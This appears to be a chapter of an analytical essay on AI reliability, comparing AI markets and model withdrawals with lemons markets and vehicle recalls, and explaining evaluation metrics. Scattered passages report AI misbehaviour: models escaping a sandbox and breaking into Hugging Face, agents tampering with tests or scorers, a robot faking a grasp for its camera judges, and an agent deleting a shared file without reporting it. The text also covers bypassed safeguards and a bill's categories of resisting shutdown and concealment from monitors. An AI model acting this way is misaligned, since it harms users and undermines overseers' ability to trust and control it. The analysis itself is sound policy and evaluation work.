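Expert reviewers can do this checking for everyone. Once a reviewer publishes failure rates on liability clauses, buyers can compare assistants before paying. Sellers may also volunteer the information. In theory, if disclosure is free and buyers can verify it, the best seller reveals its quality, then the next best, and so on, until buyers assume that a seller who discloses nothing has a bad product. Erlei and colleagues note that in practice sellers publish their favourable results and withhold the rest.

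Reviews also change what sellers work on. In research that Erlei and colleagues summarise, prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices, while public report cards for healthcare providers led some to select lower-risk patients. AI vendors can similarly tune a model to a known test. In the six-lemon case above, accuracy scores made AI worth using because only a third of lemons scored high. If more than about 58% had scored high, participants would again have lost coins by following the scores. Reviews and certification therefore help only as long as enough bad products fail them.

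### Why expensive models sell

Buyers in Akerlof's town won't pay extra for a car that looks like the others, but buyers of AI models will pay more for a model whose benchmark scores match a cheaper one's. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet consistently accounted for less than 30% of the tokens processed through OpenRouter. A later version of the paper, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, adds that firms used falling prices to move to better models. The token-weighted median benchmark score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

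This is good evidence that the AI market as a whole has not become a market for lemons. Shapiro's formula also requires such a premium, because it gives vendors of expensive models something to lose. But the premium shows only that buyers believe these models are better in some way that benchmarks don't measure. The models may be more reliable, or buyers may be paying for customer support, data protection or a familiar name.

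Buyers' habits make it harder to tell reliable models from unreliable ones. In mid-2025, about half the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied used a single model in any given month, and at most of the others, one model accounted for more than 90% of use. The researchers take this as a sign that firms try out other models without relying on them. An office that sends nearly all its contracts to one assistant has little basis for judging whether the others omit fewer clauses.

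### What a lemons market would predict

If hidden quality is holding the market back, buyers should pay for better models mainly where they can see the difference. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models near the top of the benchmarks, while much weaker models dominated translation. This fits the prediction, since people often don't read both languages and so can't check the translation. But translation may not need such capable models. A fairer comparison would use two tasks that better models improve equally, one easy to check and one hard to check, and test whether buyers pay less for the improvement on the one that is hard to check.

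Quality should also rise when someone starts to measure it. Within days of the 2025 comparison of gpt-oss-120b hosts, Microsoft corrected the setting that had lowered Azure's score. Microsoft could have made that fix anyway, so it would be stronger evidence if hosts generally improved on the tasks that testers publish but not on similar unpublished tasks.

Another test is whether vendors will offer guarantees, which move the risk from buyer to seller and cost a reliable vendor less than an unreliable one. Vendors that know their models rarely drop a clause should be willing to compensate buyers when one does, while vendors of less reliable models should hesitate. If no vendor will offer a guarantee at any reasonable price, the reason may be that vendors don't know their own failure rates either. That would be a different problem from Akerlof's, in which sellers know the quality of their cars.

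The most direct test for a lemons market is to compare the prices and failure rates of models with equal benchmark scores. In a lemons market, the more expensive models should fail just as often as the cheaper ones on work that buyers can't check. If they fail less often, buyers are somehow detecting reliability that the benchmarks miss. To run the test, someone who has the right answers would need to measure how often the models fail on contracts, medical questions and similar work.

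## Defective vehicles, recalls and the withdrawal of AI models

Car buyers have a protection that Akerlof's argument leaves out. If a car turns out to have a dangerous hidden defect, its maker must recall it, which means tracing the owners, warning them and fixing the defect for free. A recall can also mean replacing a product or withdrawing it from use. AI vendors have withdrawn models too, in one case because of a government order, and they can replace a model on their own servers far faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars. But nobody has settled how often a model may fail before it counts as defective, and hardly anyone collects the reports that would show how often models fail.

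### How a US vehicle recall works

No US authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Federal standards set minimum requirements for brakes, seat belts and other equipment, and each maker certifies that its own cars meet them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars and tests them itself. Once the cars are on the road, a recall usually goes like this:

1. Drivers send complaints to NHTSA, which publishes them. Makers also have to file regular "early warning" figures on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints. Congress added this duty in 2000, after a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres.
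2. NHTSA's investigators look for patterns. They can demand the maker's records, test parts and compare the failure rate with that of similar cars.
3. The maker decides that a safety defect exists and tells NHTSA within five working days. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall and defend the order in court.
4. The maker works out which cars have the fault. Every car has a unique 17-character identification number, which links it to factory records of its parts and state records of its owner.
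5. The maker writes to the owners, normally within 60 days, to explain the defect and the risk.
6. The maker repairs the car, replaces it or refunds its value. For cars up to 15 years old, the owner pays nothing.

American vehicle safety law barely defines a defect, so courts have had to. In a 1975 case about pickup truck wheels that tended to break, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from foreseeable misuse such as overloading. Two years later the same court found a safety defect in a steering part that mostly broke at parking speeds and had hurt few people. American law therefore considers both how often a part fails and how bad the failure could be. A similar rule for AI would make it hard for a vendor to blame users who didn't check an AI's summary of a contract against the original,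 since vendors know that most people don't.

European countries require a vehicle type to be approved before sale. The maker submits a sample vehicle to a national authority, which has it tested and approves the type for the whole European Union. The maker then certifies that each car it builds matches the sample. Approval is reliable only if the test is, and Volkswagen's diesel cars passed theirs with software that recognised an emissions test. Europe also has recalls, because some faults appear only after years of driving.

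### The General Motors ignition switch

In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) began fitting small cars, such as the Saturn Ion and Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. The engine then cut out, the power steering failed, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM's engineers knew the cars could stall but treated this as an inconvenience.

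In 2006 GM approved a stiffer ignition switch but kept the old part number. Investigators who later looked into the crashes could not work out why newer cars had fewer of them, because the records showed the same part in old and new cars. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a driver who had died compared the switch from her car with a new one and found that they were different. When a developer changes an AI model but keeps its name, people investigating its failures face the same problem.

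The safety agency, NHTSA, also missed the fault. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating why airbags in these cars had failed to inflate, but a review panel saw no clear trend in the data and declined.

GM finally recalled about 2.6 million cars in early 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, or roughly one for every 21,000 cars. At that rate, few owners could have discovered the danger by driving. While owners waited for new switches, GM told them to take everything except the key off the key ring.

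### A recall by software update

Carmakers can now fix some recalled cars with a software update instead of a garage visit. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because its Autosteer feature did too little to stop drivers from relying on it and no longer watching the road. Tesla sent the cars an update with stronger warnings and more checks on the driver's attention.

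Four months later NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked, because cars with the update had kept crashing. It also noted that drivers had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch it off. So although an update can reach every car within weeks, it may not remove the danger.

Cars that run the same software also have its flaws. Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its driverless cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck minutes apart.

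### What a recall depends on

A recall depends on five things, which AI models have to very different degrees.

| Requirement | Cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A standard or a definition of defect | Federal standards and court rulings | No general rule on how often a model may fail |
| Traceable units | An identification number on every car | Account records for hosted models, nothing for downloaded copies |
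| Incident reports | Public complaints and makers' own figures | Scattered complaints, plus reports of serious incidents under some state laws |
| An authority | NHTSA | The European Commission; no dedicated US agency |
| A remedy | Repair, replacement or refund | An earlier or corrected version, a filter, or a shutdown |

The missing definition of a defect is the hardest part to supply. A model that omits liability clauses 2% of the time might be intolerable for a law firm but harmless for a student who wants the gist of a lease. One workable rule would require vendors to state a failure rate for each use they advertise, and would treat a clearly higher rate as a defect. Failures as serious as deleting a client's files could count as defects even when they are rare, as the broken steering part did.

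User reports can reveal a rise in failures even if users miss nearly all of them. Suppose an assistant writes a million contract summaries a month and omits the liability clause from 1% of them. If users report one omission in a thousand, about ten reports will arrive each month. If a new version doubles the failure rate, about 20 will arrive. At the old failure rate, 20 or more would arrive by chance in only about 0.3% of months. But reports would also double if people requested twice as many summaries with no change in the failure rate, so an investigator would need the vendor's count of summaries for each version.

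An AI vendor can easily trace a defective model only as far as its direct customers. A carmaker that learns of a faulty part can look up which cars contain it, but an AI vendor may not know who uses the products that its customers have built on its model. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) began a public record of such dependencies. By March 2023 it covered 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations and listed 356 links between them, such as Microsoft's Bing relying on GPT-4. The researchers could record only what companies disclosed, and some entries stood for whole families of related models, whereas a vendor running a recall would need to know the exact version in each product.

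In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed that vendors prepare five kinds of remedy in advance: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, switching off some of its features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. They also described four stages of a response: preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovery. In one of their scenarios, a vendor learns that people are using its model to destabilise a small country's government. The vendor cuts the number of requests customers can make per hour, but exempts those it has already approved for safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

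O'Brien and colleagues also expected vendors to hesitate to withdraw a model, since doing so can damage a company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits and send its customers to a less careful competitor. An authority that can order every vendor to act reduces the risk of losing customers this way. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a vendor to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. The United States has no comparable law, although in June 2026 its government used export controls to similar effect.

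### Two withdrawals

OpenAI voluntarily withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025. The company said the update had done well in automated evaluations and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and the company went ahead. When users complained, OpenAI first changed the model's hidden instructions and then restored the previous version. It later said it would treat such problems as a reason to hold back a release.

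This remedy was better than a car recall because OpenAI replaced the faulty version for everyone within days, and users didn't have to do anything. But OpenAI caught the fault quickly because the model's flattery was obvious. If the update had instead doubled how often the model dropped liability clauses, few users would have noticed, and OpenAI might well have left it in place.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was closer to a recall order. Three days after their release, the US government told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so customers could still use those.

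Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The concern was therefore misuse, a matter of safety in the wider sense rather than reliability. Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details. The company had seen a demonstration in which bypassing the safeguards exposed a few minor software flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. In a contested car recall, by contrast, the manufacturer sees the agency's evidence and can respond before the agency issues a final order.

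Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review. The models returned with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known technique, and Anthropic suspects that no vendor can yet build safeguards that are impossible to bypass.

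### Marcus's call for a recall of AI agents

In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wants the government to go much further. He argues that current agents can't be trusted and should be taken off the market until companies can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes".

His case rests on a series of incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cited an Axios report of at least that many incidents, involving OpenAI and other companies. The October essay followed news of a fairly serious incident at Anthropic. When competing companies' products fail in the same way, the most likely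 cause is a design they share, and buyers can't avoid it by switching brands.

The proposed recall would be temporary, and it would exempt chatbots and an assistant that only summarises contracts. In a later essay, *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) argues that the danger comes from giving models free access to the internet when nobody can control them, however "powerful" they are. Delaying the recall puts at risk people who never chose to use an agent, much as bad brakes endanger pedestrians. Marcus does not trust disclosure as a substitute, and likens it to asking criminals to file monthly reports on their crimes.

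The number of incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has compared it with the number of tasks that agents carried out. Marcus acknowledges that most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. But even if the rate is low, the steering-part ruling suggests that regulators needn't wait for many people to be harmed before acting on an agent that can break into a stranger's computer.

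It is harder to say when such a recall would end. A carmaker can show that repaired brakes stop a car within a set distance, but no such test exists for an agent. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus proposed industry standards that would change over time, beginning with monitoring what agents do and making sure that sandboxes work. Those standards are rules for a company's conduct, so a company could follow them all and still have an agent that fails too often.

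A ban on AI agents would also be easy to evade, because a competent programmer can turn an ordinary hosted model into an agent by writing software that connects it to tools. To prevent this, regulators would have to restrict hosted models' use of tools, which would disable many harmless products. The case for recalling particular agents with a known fault is stronger than the case for recalling all agents.

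### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would create some of the missing authority. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year.

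These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, compares such controls to brakes, in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The comparison suits this part of the bill, which resembles a rule that every car must have brakes. The part that resembles a recall is the power of the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to act after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

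- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident. If the department then ordered a slowdown or shutdown, the company would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would check that it had. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but this request would not suspend the order. It could later go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

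The bill also directs the department to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", drawn from the 2023 proposal for vendors. Under this framework, a company might slow a model down, disable one capability or move users to an earlier version before shutting the model off. Unlike an emergency order, these measures could apply when there is only a credible risk of an incident.

Ordinary unreliability would rarely trigger the bill. A dropped liability clause involves no sabotage or concealment, and even if the department could add losses together, it would take seven the size of the Greate Bay casino's to pass $100 million. The bill would also exempt what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, whereas NHTSA publishes drivers' complaints. Someone choosing between two models would learn little from the bill about which one fails more often.

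The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted the bill passed before the current Congress ends.

### Copies that nobody can call back

Once a vendor has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them. It doesn't know who has copies, and anyone who has one can ignore a recall. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework for this reason. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover many of them either, because it applies only to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar and earn a great deal from it.

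Car recalls are also incomplete: owners leave perhaps a quarter to a third of recalled cars unrepaired. The vendor of a faulty AI model can publish a warning and a corrected version, and large hosts can stop offering the old one. How much this achieves depends on the fault. People who use a model to summarise contracts don't want it to drop clauses, so most who hear about a fix will install it. But if the fault is that the model helps people break into computers, those who use it for that purpose will keep the old version.

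### No single part to replace

GM could fix its cars by fitting a new switch, but a model has no equivalent part to replace, because the same weights contribute to many unrelated tasks. For example, retraining a model to stop dropping liability clauses might make it worse at handling indemnities, and nobody would know without testing both.

The Autosteer recall didn't involve a faulty part either, and existing law was still able to handle it. A recall requires a remedy that works, and a vendor can restore an old version or add a filter without finding the cause of a fault. Showing that the remedy has worked is harder. If a vendor says that it has cut the rate of dropped clauses from 2% to 1%, confirming this takes about 2,300 summaries from each version, by the sample-size formula given earlier. A vendor could easily test that many, and so could a regulator with a set of marked contracts.

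### Users who depend on the withdrawn version

The owner of a recalled car can usually keep driving it until it is repaired, but a hosted model may disappear within hours, as Fable 5 did. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points to this risk for businesses that have built their operations on one model. Users abroad also worry that a foreign government controls the kill switch. US diplomats had instructions in July 2026 to push back on such talk, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

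Some users want the old version even when the vendor thinks its replacement is better. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company soon restored the old model for paying users. A business may want to keep the old version for a more practical reason, which is that its staff already know the model's weaknesses. For example, staff in a contracts office may have learned to read the schedules themselves because their AI assistant overlooks them. With a new version, they would have to discover the weaknesses from scratch.

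A vendor can reduce disruption for users by giving notice, offering a choice of fallback, and temporarily restricting use instead of shutting the model down. GM's advice about key rings was such a restriction. An AI vendor could tell offices to stop using an assistant for contracts with schedules while it works on a correction. For most faults in reliability, that would be more proportionate than withdrawing the model.

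### Harm before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) objects to the approach of building an AI system, checking it and then deciding whether to release it. He argues that tests of a finished system can't reliably show how it will behave in use, and that an advanced system could do serious harm while its developers are still building and testing it. A car with a faulty brake line endangers nobody until it is driven on a public road, but an AI system might get out of the laboratory during testing through an internet connection or a gullible employee.

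To illustrate the first reason, Korzekwa describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts on camera, and it learned to place its hand between the object and the lens so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This is a good argument against relying on approval before sale, as European car law mainly does. It also supports recalls, because more faults will come to light in use when tests reveal fewer of them.

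The second reason does limit recalls, as the Hugging Face breach shows. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released, so there was no product to recall. The AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered the breach, because the act excludes incidents in structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Preventing a repeat would require rules on how developers contain models during tests, such as the sandbox checks that Marcus proposed.

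Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for product safety could still be part of a wider approach. He worries about catastrophes, where even a single failure before release could be too many. An assistant that drops liability clauses does its damage slowly, across thousands of contracts after release, so there is time for a recall to work if someone is tracking the failures.

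## How evaluators measure reliability

A regulator considering a recall and an office choosing an assistant both need a rule for counting a model's failures. Evaluators choose a use for the model, collect tasks that represent it, fix the test conditions, run the model on each task several times, score the results and estimate how much chance could have affected the scores. Different choices at these steps can change which model ranks highest.

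### Choosing the tasks

The office can sample its own past contracts, but public evaluators have no single user to sample from, so they pick tasks to suit a purpose. To catch elementary mistakes, Kelly and colleagues collected AI blunders that people had posted on social media, sorted them into skills such as counting objects or reordering a string of letters, and wrote new questions for each skill. They also added close variants of each question, for example by renaming the people in it.

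The researchers dropped more than half of the 315 question groups after checking them. Four people answered the first question in each group without calculators or web search, and the researchers dropped the 64 groups in which fewer than three people got it right. They dropped another 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task, which left 136.

People were right on 90.8% of the first questions in those 136 groups. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries across the whole test. People did not answer the same questions repeatedly, so the test measures how consistent models are but not whether a person would be more consistent.

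Tests of agents have faulty tasks too. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk where an agent talks to customers and changes their bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. On those tasks, the agents' accuracy was higher and their confidence ratings looked better calibrated. Errors in the answer keys had caused some confident, correct work to be graded as wrong, which made the agents look overconfident.

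### Fixing the conditions

Kelly and colleagues gave each model the question with no tools or extra instructions and used the vendor's default settings for random sampling. They also ran the models at different levels of reasoning effort, which changed the ranking on the all-sixteen measure (the share of groups in which a model gets all 16 tries right). GPT-6.2 Astra beat Gemini 4 Neon by 92.4% to 85.8% at the highest setting but lost by 74.3% to 86.8% at the low setting. An office that chose Astra for its published score and then ran it at low effort to save money would have picked the less consistent model.

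The "low" reasoning setting also differs between vendors. At that setting, Gemini 4 Neon averaged 787 reasoning tokens per question and Astra averaged 14, although vendors count these tokens differently.

An agent's reliability depends on more conditions because agents rely on other software. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times under normal conditions and again with five rewordings of the instructions. In further runs, they made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the names and formats of the data the agent received. They did not test deliberate attacks, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, includes as a test of robustness. For agents that act on outside systems or keep memories, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two properties to evaluate: whether the agent can recover from a failure, and whether people can keep it under control.

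### Scoring the results

Kelly and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare each answer with a reference answer. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% as possibly correct. That error rate is low, but the review couldn't find wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

Scoring an agent only on its end result can reward cheating. An agent asked to make a failing software test pass can repair the program or tamper with the test, and the test passes either way. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, built a tool that searches the records of its past evaluations for cheating.

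### Success once, at least once and every time

Suppose a model answers one question n times and gets c answers right. Its success rate on one try is c/n. To estimate how it would do over k tries, evaluators consider every way of choosing k answers from the n they collected. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimates are

succeeds at least once in k tries = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

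succeeds on all k tries = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k measures how often at least one of k answers is right, and pass^k measures how often all k are right. Kelly and colleagues used six answers per question and k = 4, which gives 15 possible sets of four answers. If five of the six answers are right, every set includes a right answer, so the model scores 100% on pass@k. Only 5 of the 15 sets leave out the wrong answer, so it scores 33% on pass^k.

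A simpler estimate is the success rate raised to the fourth power, (5/6)⁴, or 48%. On average, this estimate overstates a model's consistency, because lucky runs raise it by more than unlucky runs lower it.

Kelly and colleagues score a group of four questions by multiplying the four all-tries scores together, which makes the measure very sensitive to small slips. A model that gets 23 of 24 answers right across a group scores 33%, and one that misses the same question twice scores 7%. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions.

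### Two models that both score 90%

Model A solves each task with probability 0.9, independently on each try. Model B always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 90% on one try.

| Tries at each task | A succeeds at least once | A succeeds every time | B, on both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 43% | 90% |

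Over eight tries at each task, A succeeds every time on 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), while B does so on 90%. A looks better than B if one success is enough, but far worse if every try has to succeed.

B is easier to rely on for repeated work. A company that runs the same 50 reports every month can check each report once, find the five or so that B gets wrong, and give those to a person. B will then get the other 45 right every month. A will also get about five reports wrong each month, but different ones each time.

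As with the assistant that overlooks schedules, this helps only if someone can recognise the tasks that B fails. If every task is new, B loses its advantage, because both models have a 43% chance of getting eight different, randomly chosen tasks right.

A can even be the better choice for one-off work, because running it again helps. Taking the majority answer from three runs on a yes/no question raises A's success rate to 97.2%, and five runs raise it to 99.1%. Disagreement between runs is also a sign that an answer may be wrong. Rerunning B doesn't help, because it repeats the same wrong answer every time. Repeated runs cost more, though, and they don't help when the task is an action such as sending an email or deleting a folder.

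Rabanser and colleagues turn this difference into a consistency score. If p is the share of tries on which a model succeeds at one task, the score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. It is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time on every task. A scores 0.64 and B scores 1. They also measure whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. They found that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

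### Where real models fall

The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 tries in a group had to succeed.

Much of that drop comes from requiring 16 successes instead of one. If the models failed at random like model A, with a single-try average of 96.9%, only about 60% of groups would have 16 successes. If they failed only on whole groups, like model B, the figure would stay at 96.9%. The real models fall between the two, so their failures are more concentrated than independent errors would be.

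GPT-6.2 Astra is close to model B on individual questions. It would succeed at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and on all four tries on 97.5%, so nearly all its failures come from a few questions that it hardly ever gets right. GPT-6.2 Sol is a little more like model A, and its corresponding figures are 98.4% and 95.8%. Both differences between the models are small enough to be due to chance.

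Mistakes in reading images, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects, made up 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning effort helped much less with images than with text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high effort raised the all-sixteen score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

The large share of picture questions is another reason not to read these figures as failure rates for ordinary office work.

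### Stability under rewording

A user who asks for "the liability terms" and one who asks "who pays if something goes wrong" should get the same clause. Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of stability as

rewording score = accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original instructions

with a maximum of 1. If an assistant gets 190 of 200 summaries right with the office's usual instructions and 171 right with a paraphrase, its score is 0.9.

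The researchers found that most models coped well with failed tools and changed data formats but varied considerably in their sensitivity to rewording. The simulated faults may have been too mild to reveal differences between the models, and the researchers say that their changes to the agents' environment cover only part of what happens in practice.

The score can also miss instability. An assistant that fails on ten contracts with one wording and on ten different contracts with another has the same accuracy both times, so it gets a perfect score. Comparing results contract by contract would reveal the problem. Kelly and colleagues' group measure does something similar by requiring a model to answer all four related questions correctly.

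### Whether confidence ratings are informative

Expected calibration error, described earlier, has the following formula for N answers, n_b of them in confidence group b:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

Suppose an assistant is 95% confident in each of 300 summaries and gets 90% of them right, and is 70% confident in each of another 200 and gets 75% right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 5 percentage points in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.05. The assistant is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the errors don't cancel because the formula uses absolute differences.

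The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, or how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the Brier score from 1 to get their overall score for predictability.

That choice favours accurate models. The assistant in the earlier example rated all 500 summaries at 98% and got 490 right. Its Brier score is 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98², or about 0.02, so its predictability score is 0.98. Yet its ratings are useless for finding the ten bad summaries. This metric depends on accuracy, although the researchers describe their metrics as independent of it. A buyer who wants to know which answers to check should look at discrimination separately. In the researchers' tests, discrimination generally improved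 in recent models at the airline help desk but not in general assistant work.

### Weighting failures by severity

To account for severity, Rabanser and colleagues have a language model look for broken rules in the record of each task, such as an unauthorised booking change. Each violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The safety score is then

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

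An agent that misfiles a document in 4% of tasks, at low severity, scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.99. An agent that permanently deletes a folder in 1% of tasks, at high severity, also scores 0.99. Under these weights, one deletion counts as much as four misfilings, and few offices would agree with that. If a deletion is as bad as 100 misfilings, the second agent does 25 times as much harm as the first. The right weights depend on what the buyer stands to lose, so no measurement can settle them.

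At the help desk, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and the newest models committed far fewer violations overall. Rabanser and colleagues still leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate condition that an agent has to meet, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would score well on average.

Severe failures are also hard to count because they make up a small share of all failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported online. It rates 41% as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about severe failures than minor ones. If 3.4% of failures were severe for an agent that fails on 2% of tasks,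 it would cause severe harm about once in 1,500 tasks. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate that high would take about 4,400 runs without a severe failure.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and that the company runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

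| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain, since the 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A vendor's name is a poor guide to reliability, as Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

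An average over 25 scenarios can hide the same difference that separates models A and B. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. An office could work around the first agent's cheating by keeping it away from that kind of task, but it would need the results for each scenario to tell the two agents apart.

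Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It wrote the scenarios too, so the 0.8% rate applies to those scenarios, not to the work an office would give the agent.

### Error bars

An error bar shows how much a score might have changed if the evaluators had picked different tasks of the same kind. Kelly and colleagues calculate theirs with a clustered bootstrap. A computer draws 136 groups at random from the 136 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times, and the error bar is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

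The clustered method draws whole groups of answers because the answers within a group are related. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 3,264 answers were all independent, the error bar on its single-try score would be about ±0.5 points, but the clustered method gives ±1.5.

Repeating tasks doesn't make up for testing too few of them. Suppose an evaluator runs each model 800 times, on 100 tasks with eight tries each. The error bar on the average success rate is about ±2 points for model A but ±6 points for model B, because B gets the same result each time it repeats a task. With 800 different tasks and one try each, the error bar is about ±2 points for both, but the evaluator can no longer tell A from B. Evaluators who care about consistency therefore need many tasks and a few repeats of each.

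Readers should also check what an error bar covers. Rabanser and colleagues plot one standard error on each side, while Kelly and colleagues plot 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data.

To compare two models on the same questions, evaluators should put the error bar on the difference. For each group i, they subtract one model's score from the other's to get dᵢ. With M groups, and s as the standard deviation of these differences, the 95% interval is

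average of dᵢ ± 1.96 × s / √M

GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 5.5 points on the all-sixteen measure (92.4% ± 4.3 against 86.9% ± 5.2). If the two models' results were unrelated across groups, the error bar on the difference would be √(4.3² + 5.2²), or about ±6.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. If both models tend to struggle with the same groups, part of the variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the error bar shrinks to about ±4.8 points, and the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The models' separate error bars overlap in both cases, so overlap alone doesn't show that two models are equally good.

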